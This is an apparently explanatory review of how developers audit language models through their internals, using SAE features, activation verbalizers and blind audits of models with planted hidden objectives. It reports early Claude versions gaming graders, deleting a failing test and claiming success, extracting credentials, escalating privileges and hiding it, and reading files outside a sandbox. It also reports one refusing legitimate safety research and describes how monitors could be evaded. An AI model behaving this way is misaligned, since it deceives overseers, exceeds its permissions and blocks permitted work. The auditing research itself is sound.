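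Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. Let $L$ be the model's loss on that answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. If $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

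The first factor shows whether moving further along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely. The second measures how far the activation exceeds its average along that direction. Suppose the activation along $d_i$ is 5, the average is 1, and the loss gradient along $d_i$ is −0.2 for a bad answer. Then $\delta = 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, so setting the feature back to its average would raise the loss on the bad answer by about 0.8. If the gradient is 0.1 for a good answer to the same prompt, $\delta$ is −0.4. The difference of 1.2 means the feature favours the bad answer over the good one.

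Measuring this effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. Attribution scores them all with one gradient calculation per answer. The formula assumes that the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, which is often untrue, so the researchers checked the top 100 features by steering. The calculation doesn't use the SAE's encoder and would work with any list of directions. The SAE supplies a long list of directions that a person may be able to interpret.

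They tried the method on a model trained to give bad health advice, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, ranking features by attribution put more features that could cause or suppress the fault in the top 100 than ranking them by change in activation did.

In both cases, steering with the same feature had the largest effect of any feature listed, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate this feature as long political arguments, but described the model's answers under steering as provocative and incendiary. The researchers labeled the feature "provocative". An auditor who relied on the description of the activating texts might well have overlooked it.

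*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the search to the training data. It uses diffing to find features that shift because the examples are misaligned, not merely because of their subject, and keeps the 200 that rise most and the 200 that fall most for each subject. People then choose among these by their descriptions, giving priority to features about jailbreaks, deception, mockery and other expected themes. They could easily discard a feature with the misleading description above.

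### What the findings changed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It based the model's safety level, which determines the required safeguards, on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the feature audit did not affect that decision. The audit did change how Anthropic interpreted its other results. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of Claude's improvement on certain tests. Without the audit, the absence of misbehaviour in 100 honeypots might have looked like a complete success.

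Google DeepMind goes further and says that Claude was "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass", but Anthropic's findings don't support that. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was trying to fool anyone, and suspects that noticing a test may remind Claude of its principles. The practical problem is the same either way, because a situation that doesn't look like a test wouldn't remind Claude of them.

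Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. It also stopped using honeypot-like scenarios to train a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of that model brought up testing unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both could tell tests from real use when asked. Claude's remarks about tests were reason enough to change the training, so little of the credit belongs to the features. Later Claude audits have also used other tools to look for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, revealed unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

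At OpenAI, the main published effect was on research. Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about SAEs, and the company's next studies looked for protective features and better ways to find causes. Wang and colleagues also advised developers to prioritize checking the data they use near the end of training. They gave this advice alongside the retraining results, which did not depend on features. OpenAI also proposed a general early warning system that would monitor features such as the toxic persona during training, but its 2025 papers do not describe any training run that it stopped or changed because a feature became more active.

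## Developer audits that watch features during training

In 2026 Anthropic built something close to the warning system that OpenAI had proposed. While training Claude Mythos Preview, it repeatedly checked samples of the training transcripts for unusually active features. According to the model's April system card, Anthropic sometimes fixed problems these checks exposed. It offered the model only to a limited group of partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

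### From a list of concepts to a flagged transcript

Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if that behavior is cheating. A developer therefore needs to know how the model got its results, but there are far too many transcripts for people to read.

Anthropic used feature monitoring to investigate deception by Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it monitored features on a fraction of the training transcripts. It did this on a larger scale for Mythos Preview.

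The researchers began with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built matched pairs of examples with and without each concept and used them to find the corresponding SAE features. The researchers added other features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. They then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the transcript. If $z_{i,t}$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$, the pipeline flagged the transcript when

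$$\max_t z_{i,t} > q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the 99th percentile of the same maximum in a calibration set.

By design, about one ordinary transcript in a hundred exceeds the threshold for any given feature. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, so most flags are probably uninteresting. In the Opus 4.6 audit, features for evaluation awareness were active for a genuine reason in about one reinforcement learning transcript in a thousand. At a 99th-percentile threshold, a concept that rare would account for at most a tenth of a feature's flags.

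A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups in which a feature was active for a trivial reason, such as Claude reading about deception or writing a deceptive character. They then filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves. This filtering is necessary, but if it relies on the text, it may discard transcripts that look innocent, and those are the ones where a feature could add the most to what a reader already sees.

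Anthropic never used feature values directly as a training signal. Penalising a deception feature might teach the model to deceive without activating it, and the developer could then no longer use that feature to detect deception. Alibaba's team did penalise features when it trained Qwen models not to switch languages, but unwanted Chinese is easy to spot without a feature, so losing the features as monitors would have mattered less.

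Researchers could also use the matched pairs that pick out a deception feature to compute a contrastive vector, as Goodfire does for its reward-hacking monitors. Anthropic does not compare the two methods. The SAE may have added little for concepts already on the list. It was probably more useful for the unlisted features that researchers noticed while reading transcripts.

### Three flagged episodes

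In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview searched the computer's files for anything about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another episode, the model was working in a web browser, decided its tools were inadequate, and found a way to run system commands through the application finder. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it did so. In both cases the commands alone showed the behaviour, and an LLM judge reading the transcripts would probably have noticed it too.

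The third episode is less obvious from the text. The task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the idea, though the solution was valid and a reader might have called it resourceful. Anthropic worries that if training rewards an action the model represents as wrong, the model may learn to ignore restrictions more generally, much as GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on bad advice.

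Here the feature drew attention to a flaw in the training task that would not have been visible from the result alone. But the moral interpretation depends heavily on the feature's label, because a feature that usually activates on guilt might also activate on an awkward workaround.

### Describing activations in words

To study single transcripts more closely, Anthropic uses activation verbalizers, which it called activation oracles in the Opus 4.6 card. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train one. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to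 rebuild the activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The arrangement resembles an SAE with a few paragraphs of text in the middle instead of a list of feature values. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

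Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their verbalizers reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first train the verbalizer to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty during the main training also helps keep the descriptions in ordinary language.

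The verbalizer still invents details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Because the verbalizer's early training used summaries, a description may also reflect what the text looks like rather than how the model interprets it. The phrase "malicious code" beside malicious code is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the code as malicious.

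Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

Verbalizers can describe concepts for which an SAE has no feature, and nobody has to label their output, but they are slow. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer generated 256 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 2.56 million tokens. An SAE encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per token. Features are therefore better for scanning many transcripts, and verbalizers for examining a few.

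Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the mention of vodka, and an SAE feature for Russia was also active before that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

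### Two risky coding sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions in which its staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for coding. In one, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory.

The transcript showed all of this. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the one for unsafe code peaked when the model proposed reading the memory. The verbalizer's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

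In another session, the features and the verbalizer suggested different interpretations. A safety classifier had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these. A reviewer who saw only the features might have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving. But the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate and "the right call".

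Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that the features represented getting around a check, without any belief that this was wrong. That may be so, but the labels leave a lot of room for interpretation, since in the same card Anthropic takes the guilt feature in the file-emptying episode as a sign that the model did consider its action wrong.

### Two cover-ups

Anthropic found a few rare cases in which an early version also hid what it had done, and examined two of them. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

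In the first case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and described this approach in writing as "sneaky". It also made the code disable itself after running, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

The comment's explanation is technically plausible, so evidence from inside the model is more useful here than in the other cases. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the cleanup, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". Their agreement makes concealment a more likely motive, but the two methods are not fully independent because both use the same model's activations. Code that looks like malware could affect both, whatever the motive.

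In the second case, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, and its motive was clear without an SAE because it wrote that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

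The features were more useful for deciding whether the model had looked up the answer on purpose. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. An inactive feature is usually weak evidence, but this SAE clearly had features for cheating, so their inactivity during the search suggests an accident. The verbalizer's output, which included phrases such as "I cannot undo seeing this information", is also consistent with an accident.

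### Why turning up a risk feature caused refusals

Anthropic returned to the session about signing credentials and steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Turning the feature up moderately made the model search for credentials less often. Instead, it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but in this case the model never considered looking for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. General damage to the model does not explain the refusals, because they began well before the steering was strong enough to make it incoherent.

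In some other situations, a moderate increase in a feature made the bad behaviour more common, while a larger one made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. A simple formula shows how this could produce both effects:

$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{considers}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{refuses, having considered})\big)$$

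Suppose an unsteered model considers an action in 60% of runs and refuses in 5% of those, so it acts in 57% of all runs. A small increase in the feature might raise consideration to 75% and refusal to 10%, and the model would then act in about 68% of runs. A larger increase might raise them to 90% and 80%, and the model would act in only 18% of runs. Turning the feature down until the model considered the action in only 10% of runs would also make the action rare, even if the model never refused.

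To support this explanation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with contrastive vectors for emotions, which it had made from stories about characters feeling them. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the cosine similarity was only 0.13, so each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length. The feature may instead represent a judgement, without any emotion, that something is unsafe, and Claude's training teaches it to refuse things it judges unsafe.

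One case in the Opus 4.6 audit fits this simpler explanation. The model sometimes refused to help with legitimate safety research, including a project to make tests more realistic. Anthropic found that features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's request, before the model had written anything. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one.

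In another case from that audit, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception led the researchers to suspect a deliberate lie. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another on the way to an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. Deception features were active after the model gave the number, so it probably recognised the misstatement but hadn't planned it.

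An active deception or risk feature can therefore mean that the model is planning something, suspects the user, has noticed its own mistake or is about to refuse. The feature is good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for deciding what the model intended. This ambiguity also complicates comparisons between snapshots of a model. If a risk feature becomes less active during training, the model may have become safer or less cautious.

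Contrastive vectors also had effects that their names don't suggest. Anthropic cut off coding transcripts just before Mythos Preview did something destructive, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It then had the model continue each transcript many times while steering it with emotion vectors, personality vectors and SAE features. Calm emotions, such as "peaceful", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Unpleasant emotions, such as paranoia, and careful personalities, such as "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Anthropic singled out only these groups of emotion and personality vectors as having reliable effects, even though it had picked SAE features that looked relevant.

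### What a text search found

Anthropic also tested whether training had caused this kind of misbehaviour. It took transcripts flagged for various bad actions, cut each off just before the action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue it. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common.

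The researchers had trouble explaining these changes with features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so the same increase in activation could affect behaviour differently at different times. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature affected the behaviour and how much its activation had changed.

In some cases a much simpler method worked. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had reinforced very similar actions. Anthropic suspects that such examples, rather than a general change inside the model, caused at least some of the misbehaviour.

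This was a harder problem than the one OpenAI had solved with its toxic persona feature, because Mythos Preview had been trained for a long time on many kinds of task. A text search finds only training data that shares wording with the behaviour, so it would not have connected bad advice about cars with a suggestion to rob a bank. But it takes almost no effort, so a developer would be sensible to try it before looking at features.

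### Evaluation awareness without SAE features

In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAE features helped Anthropic identify evaluation awareness as a problem. Anthropic included evaluation awareness in its feature monitoring for Mythos Preview, but used other tools for its main measurements and for steering.

To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated conversations, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. It found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly without any mention of a test in the model's own text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the verbalizer indicated evaluation awareness in only seven, or about 0.3%. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since the simulated conversations often involved high stakes. Anthropic acknowledges that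 false positives may be more common in high-stakes conversations, even real ones.

A contrastive probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. At least one of the two must be a poor measure, and nobody has an independent record of what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only that their verbalizers behave as expected, indicating evaluation awareness more often on tests than on real traffic, and less often after researchers make a test more realistic.

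For steering, Anthropic used three contrastive vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. As controls, it made vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments had no such control. Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. The rate was still lower than in Opus 4.6 without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

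Anthropic points out in the Opus 4.6 card that these results may underestimate how safe the model is in real use, because considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises attempts at misuse.

The effect on deception was apparently larger in Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of that model's alignment assessment. The review, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, lists this finding among the concerns that had received the most attention inside Anthropic.

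#### A missing feature for graders

The SAE also seems to have missed something that the verbalizer detected. In one training episode, Mythos Preview used macros despite an instruction not to, then added an unused variable declaring that it had used none. In another, it had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

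The model never wrote about a grader in either episode, but the verbalizer's output mentioned one, at about 10% of the tokens in the second episode. Anthropic found that a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but it found none for awareness of a grader. The company trusts the verbalizer and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

This is reasonable, but the model had read in its instructions for the second episode that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so the verbalizer may partly have been describing those instructions. Anthropic also did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour. It was less cautious in its public summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, where it wrote that the method revealed in a case of cheating that Claude was "internally thinking about how to avoid detection".

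### From features to an AI investigator

Anthropic repeated the feature monitoring for Opus 4.7, but by September 2026 its published analysis of its models' internals relied on a different method. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a Claude agent that reads a transcript with the help of a verbalizer. The agent looks for places where the model's activations suggest something that its text does not. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them. Anthropic had used a similar agent for Claude Opus 5 in July.

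| Model | Date of card | Tools for reading activations | Steering against evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | SAE features | SAE features, contrastive vectors |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | SAE features, attribution graphs, verbalizer | Contrastive vectors |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features, verbalizer, emotion and personality vectors | Contrastive vectors |
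| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Verbalizer | None in the analysis of internals |

In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". The claim was false, because the model had no tool for running code. The verbalizer's output described the model as inventing the experiment, which suggests the model was not simply confused. In another case, the model gave a dependent user sensible advice over many simulated months, while the verbalizer's output described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. Anthropic says such findings resemble those from earlier models and does not consider any of them a sign of serious misalignment.

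Anthropic does not explain why SAE features are absent from this analysis. The missing grader feature is one likely reason, and an agent can also use a verbalizer's plain language more easily than a list of features with doubtful labels. However, features helped select transcripts to examine in the Mythos Preview pipeline, so they could in principle have flagged one whose text looked harmless. For Mythos 5.1, a monitor of the model's behaviour selected the transcripts, so misbehaviour that leaves no obvious trace in the text may never reach the verbalizer.

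Watching features during training could become more important if models stop mentioning that they suspect a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Mowshowitz predicts that future versions of Claude Opus will get better at recognising tests but will say so less often, sometimes for strategic reasons and sometimes because it is too obvious to mention. Evaluation awareness already makes outside testing difficult. Apollo Research tested early versions of Opus 4.6 shortly before release and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would provide little evidence about its alignment.

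One of Anthropic's outside testing partners found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Further investigation showed that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity but acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed it.

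## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Blind audits let researchers check their interpretations against a known answer, the planted behaviour, which Anthropic lacked when it interpreted Claude's features. Researchers can also repeat an audit with and without features to see whether the features help. They helped in the best-known exercise, but mainly when the SAE had been trained on the same documents used to plant the behaviour.

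### A hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 without knowing what was wrong with it. Its trainers had given it the objective of earning high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as one towards chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as one against answers that tell people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide the reason. Hiding the reason also served the objective, because one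 of the invented biases was against answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training.

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). SAE features offered one way to find it. In a layer just before the middle of the model, researchers found features for reward-model bias that were active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. An auditor who finds such a feature can read the texts that activate it, which may include the invented documents, and then ask the model for a recipe to see whether it includes chocolate.

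Other methods needed no access to activations. The model had learned to keep its secret when replying as the assistant, but not in other roles. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the original exercise, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a text that described the assistant from outside. At the higher rate, 20 samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one that reveals something. Auditors could also search the training data for the invented study.

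### Agents that repeat the audit

A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows which behaviour was planted. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

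A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, often because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent runs would already have a 43% chance of at least one success, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or combining their findings lost some correct answers.

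Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. But the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A developer could legitimately train an SAE on its own training data, but searching that data directly takes far fewer resources. The text searches in the Mythos Preview audit support the same conclusion.

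In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an SAE and an activation verbalizer on generic data. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any set-up. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer helped, and agents using it could succeed without access to any training data.

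This comparison somewhat favours the verbalizer. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study, which the generic SAE could get only from activations. The researchers also found that their grading rules undervalued evidence from inside the model and changed them to give it more credit, which could have helped the SAE too but did not.

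In this case, knowing where to look mattered more than having another tool. Agents using search alone did well when they had only the documents from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents with the full training data did worse, apparently because they expected the fault to come from the later stage and spent their time there.

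### A public SAE on an open copy

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it so others could try to audit it. After they trained this copy harder against confessing, writing as the user or describing the assistant from outside no longer revealed anything. They then tried Goodfire's public SAE for the original Llama, whose training data did not include the invented documents.

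They summed each feature's activation on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in one of the model's training sets, and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. Feature 30277 stood out because it was active both on the invented documents and where the model quoted a country's population for no reason, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. This suggests that a public SAE can pick up a connection created by later training, contrary to what the failure of the generic SAE for Haiku might imply.

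An auditor might still have overlooked the feature. In the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and a label based on those texts would not include pleasing graders. The researchers already knew about the planted behaviour when they looked, and they used prompts from the data that had trained the model to act on the biases. They did not run a blind audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

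An independent researcher then looked for signs of concealment in the open model, using 3,573 prompts, each paired with one answer that hid the objective and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the activations over each answer and passed the average through a public SAE. Of 65,536 features, the researcher reported 43 as more active on the concealing answers at a strict statistical threshold, although one of the five listed as examples does not meet it. One feature responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the question before an evasive reply. A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, traces four of the features through the stages of training.

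These features may reflect the wording of an evasive answer more than an intention to hide something. On the same answers, the praise feature showed about half as large a difference in the original Llama, which had no secret, as in the trained model. Another feature showed a difference only after training, which is more interesting. But the answers came from the data that had taught the model to conceal its objective, and an LLM judge could probably have told the confessions from the evasions. If a model never confessed, an auditor would have no confessions to compare with its evasions.

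The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the final answers. Some loss is expected, since both versions share the same prompt. If the answer makes up a tenth of the conversation, averaging over all of it shrinks the difference tenfold. The statistical test may also have made the signal harder to detect. The write-up describes a paired test, which would cancel out differences between conversations, but the published code runs an unpaired one. The code also cuts texts off after 512 tokens, which would remove the final answer from a long conversation if the researcher kept that limit.

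Averaging activations before encoding them is also awkward because ordinary SAEs learn from single tokens. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn. These are meant to make transcripts easier to study, since even a short one can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

### AuditBench

Results from one planted objective may not apply to others. To build AuditBench's 56 models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and praise reserved for Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either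 a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any of them was right. This is more forgiving than a real audit, where nine wrong guesses would waste a lot of time. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model.

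| Set-up | What it adds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes many user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The model continues many replies from given opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
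| Petri | Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A contrastive vector for honest answers | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that another model writes up to 100 varied inputs and runs them all at once. These three tools did best, and none of them reads activations.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools that use the model's internals were activation oracles, which are trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with a contrastive vector made from openings that draw out confessions. SAEs therefore did worse than a contrastive vector here too, although the honesty vector shows that a badly chosen one can be worse than using none.

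The SAE tool may have helped less because it gave the agent a fixed list of features from 50 general prompts and could not analyse conversations the agent chose. Such prompts may never activate the features relevant to a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic. The tool also ranked features by how active they were, not by how much they had changed from the original Llama, so it did not use the model diffing that had worked for OpenAI. But activation oracles did better with the same kind of fixed prompts, and the agents that investigated Haiku gained nothing from an SAE either.

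#### One success for the SAE

SAE features helped most with a model that argues against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

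The case is also not a fully independent test of the tools, because the researchers tuned them on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. They used the same 12 to choose how strictly to filter out incoherent groups of features.

#### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it. In one example, a model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is close to the answer, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. The agent had to think of the right hypothesis among many, whereas someone who already knew the behaviour would have recognised the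 clue.

Sometimes the agent doesn't use a tool it has. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did, which helps explain why the scaffolded version was so much better. A tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and steering for honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an SAE's long lists of features pose a similar problem, because the agent doesn't know in advance which features matter.

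A better auditor than Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, might close some of this gap. But on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. Each of these success rates comes from 224 runs, so an improvement of that size could easily be chance.

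### Planted and natural behaviours

Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave obvious traces. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but not mentioned in the conversation. Features and other activation tools are well suited to this. Real faults may develop more gradually, over long training on many tasks, and leave less obvious traces.

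Success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, the average success rate in AuditBench was 51.3% on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type is closer to a real misaligned model. A data error in the planting also made some AuditBench models write the user's next message after their own, so the researchers had to retrain those models and repeat the experiments.

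*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic exercise, in which a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified which three of five models were saboteurs. These were easier targets because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of whether an audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

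The best evidence on natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). An agent searched models' answers, mostly to real user prompts, for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

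With thousands of such investigations, the researchers could test whether an interpretability tool helps to explain a behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the chance that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a verbalizer. With the SAE, it could make five requests, each for the 15 most active features on each of up to 32 tokens, which gave up to 2,400 labelled readings. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings.

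Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they describe what is present without identifying what causes what. An SAE might show features for random numbers and for a range, but both are already visible in the code. The tools sometimes supplied a useful clue, but about as often they missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. A weak auditor can't fully explain the failure, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than the agent in AuditBench.

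The test did not allow steering, because changing the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It therefore doesn't bear on the use of features to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is also limited because most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model trying to fool a grader may have clearer features for what it is doing.

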